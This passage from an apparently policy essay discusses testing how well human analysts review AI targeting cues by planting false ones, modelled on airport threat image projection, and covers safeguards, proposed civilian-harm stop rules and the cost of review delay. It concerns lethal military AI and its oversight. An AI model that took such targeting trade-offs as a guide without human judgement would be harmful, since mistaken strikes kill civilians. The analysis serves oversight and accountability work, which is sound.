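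The test includes real cues because a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score on the false ones. Suppose the same people approve 48 of 50 real cues. They can tell real from false to some extent, but not well. In the earlier tile example, where 26 per cent of cues were right before review, their review would raise that share only to 33 per cent. If they had approved 35 of the 50 real cues, the same proportion as of the false ones, the share would not have risen at all.

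Airports already run a similar test on working staff. Threat image projection inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into scans of real baggage and records whether the screener reacts. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport detected 88 per cent of the fakes on average. At many airports, EU rules bar screeners who score below a minimum from working until they retrain and pass a test. The fakes also give screeners regular feedback on a task in which real threats almost never occur.

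The fakes have to be believable, because the test will overstate the skill of reviewers who learn to spot the signs of a fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these fake images. The screeners judged that 34 per cent had a visible fault or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 per cent for fakes added to loose items in trays, but only 8 per cent for fakes added to bags.

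Testers can draw planted cues for hidden vehicles from the detector's past mistakes, but a force only knows about the mistakes that somebody caught, which are probably the ones that are easier to spot. Testers could get harder examples by putting dummies, wrecks and tractors under nets on a training ground and filming them with the drones that crews normally use. They would also need thermal images and earlier footage of each object, because a reviewer who asked for a second source and found nothing would guess that the cue was planted.

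Armies also need to measure missed threats, as the airport test does. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged, but he gave no test data. A force could hide real vehicles in footage that the software has left unmarked and count how many its analysts find.

### Keeping the test away from the weapons

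On 9 November 1979, data simulating a missile attack reached the live computers of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says the data ran for three minutes, and eight minutes passed before NORAD was confident that no attack was under way. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported that the military later built a separate site for developing and testing the software.

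A force should therefore begin with recorded footage on a network that has no connection to any weapon. If it also wanted to test reviewers during operations, it would need several safeguards:

- The weapons network should accept only cues that carry a code from a live sensor. Planted cues would never have one, so a lost "test" label could not turn one into a fire order.
- A controller outside the review team should know every planted cue and be able to withdraw it.
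- Planted cues should stay off the shared map, where other units might act on them.
- If a reviewer asks for another look, the controller should supply recorded footage, so that no real drone leaves its task.
- The system should reveal the fake as soon as the reviewer has decided.
- The controller should stop the test when the team is under attack or has a backlog.

Even with these safeguards, a reviewer may mistake a real cue for a planted one and approve it carelessly, believing that nothing will happen. That is a good reason to do most of the testing on recordings. Reviewers may try harder in a test, though, so a force could run the recordings during ordinary night shifts, with the usual number of cues.

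### Proposals since the Iran campaign

Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force argues in *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (The Washington Institute, November 2026) that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. A force could find out whether its analysts know this by planting cues for them to review.

Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that Western forces cannot target at machine speed under their present model of oversight and should redesign it. He wants allied governments to agree now which judgements will stay human, and to use the same technology to improve oversight. He also notes that in British targeting doctrine, the legal adviser considers whether a strike could comply with the law, while the policy adviser considers whether it should happen. Planted cues can test whether a reviewer recognises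 a tractor, but they cannot test the policy adviser's judgement in the same way, because there is no known correct answer to whether a lawful strike would split a coalition.

Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) makes the most demanding proposal. It calls on Congress to require three things when there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm: a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and the approval process, and a public explanation of the system's role. Hudson borrows the idea from software engineering, where some teams stop releasing new versions once a service has exceeded an agreed level of failure. The Red Cross had already recommended reviews after operations, and retesting or suspending systems when doubts arise about their reliability or legality.

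A stop rule would give commanders a strong reason to find errors early, and Congress would not have to wait for a leak to learn what happened. But the rule's effect would depend heavily on how "grave", "credible" and "comparable" were defined. Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, so a broad definition of "comparable" could have stopped most of the campaign. An enemy might also stage or exaggerate civilian deaths to trigger a suspension. And the rule would not apply if reviewers approved strikes that wasted hundreds of munitions on dummies in empty fields, because no civilians would have died.

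The official proposals are more modest. The defence bill that the US House of Representatives passed in July 2026 would create a programme to report and track AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The programme could only record mistakes that somebody had noticed. The House committee's text would also extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that supports target development or recommends attacks, Hudson reports. That would help with target-finding software that Directive 3000.09 does not cover.

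No armed force appears to publish review time per cue, false-approval rates or similar measures. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the American, British and NATO standards, and all three depend on the word "appropriate". Officials usually answer questions about review by saying that people decide. Hegseth told senators in spring 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions" (quoted in Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*).

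### What slower review costs

The main objection to all this is delay. A vehicle driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers two kilometres in three minutes. If the drone loses sight of it for that long, the crew must search up to about 13 square kilometres. Lyngaas notes that in war, the side that makes decisions faster has an advantage.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) argues that a force which deliberately shortens the time for checking cannot use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. This is persuasive for fixed targets on a list that planners drew up themselves, but less so when the enemy's actions determine how much time there is to check.

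Some of the largest gains in speed have no bearing on strike approval. According to The Washington Institute, the head of US Air Force special operations credited AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A force can send such warnings instantly and still take three minutes to review a strike, because a false warning may make a crew turn needlessly, while a mistaken approval may kill a farmer.

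Record-keeping also takes time, but software can automatically log the times, the images opened and how old they were, so a person only has to enter the reason for the decision. Crews who fly drones without a link will still have gaps in their records.

Secrecy is harder to get around. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* says that the degree of human oversight of AI in the Iran campaign "remains unclear", given how sensitive and complex targeting is. Forces can legitimately withhold some results, because an enemy who learned that reviewers approved strikes on 70 per cent of dummies would build more dummies. But they could still show the full results to an inspector general or a parliamentary committee with security clearance, and publish overall figures later.

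How much delay a force can accept depends mostly on what the vehicle is doing. The table illustrates this with invented figures for 100 cues, 60 real and 40 false. Reviewers pass 58 real cues and 28 false ones after a quick look, and 56 real cues and 8 false ones after a three-minute look. In this example, no parked vehicle escapes the drone watching it, but half of the launchers fire and leave within the three minutes.

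| Situation | Real targets struck | Wrong objects struck |
|---|---|---|
| Quick look | 58 | 28 |
| Three-minute look, parked vehicles under continuous watch | 56 | 8 |
| Three-minute look, launchers about to fire | 28 | 8 |

For the parked vehicles, slower review prevents 20 wrong strikes but misses two real targets. The howitzer in our example, silent under its net with a drone overhead, belongs in this group. If its crew starts the engine, the operator will see it move and can decide then. While the drone waits, it can't search elsewhere and the enemy may shoot it down, but the reviewer has time to get a thermal image.

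Spending the same three minutes on launchers means losing 30 real targets, and each launcher that fires may kill people. A commander could reasonably accept a quicker review for launchers, especially if one is visibly raising a missile, which a tractor or a simple dummy cannot do. The force can also prepare in advance by marking inhabited buildings, updating its record of friendly positions and agreeing what evidence is enough for approval. The reviewer then has to check only what has changed since.
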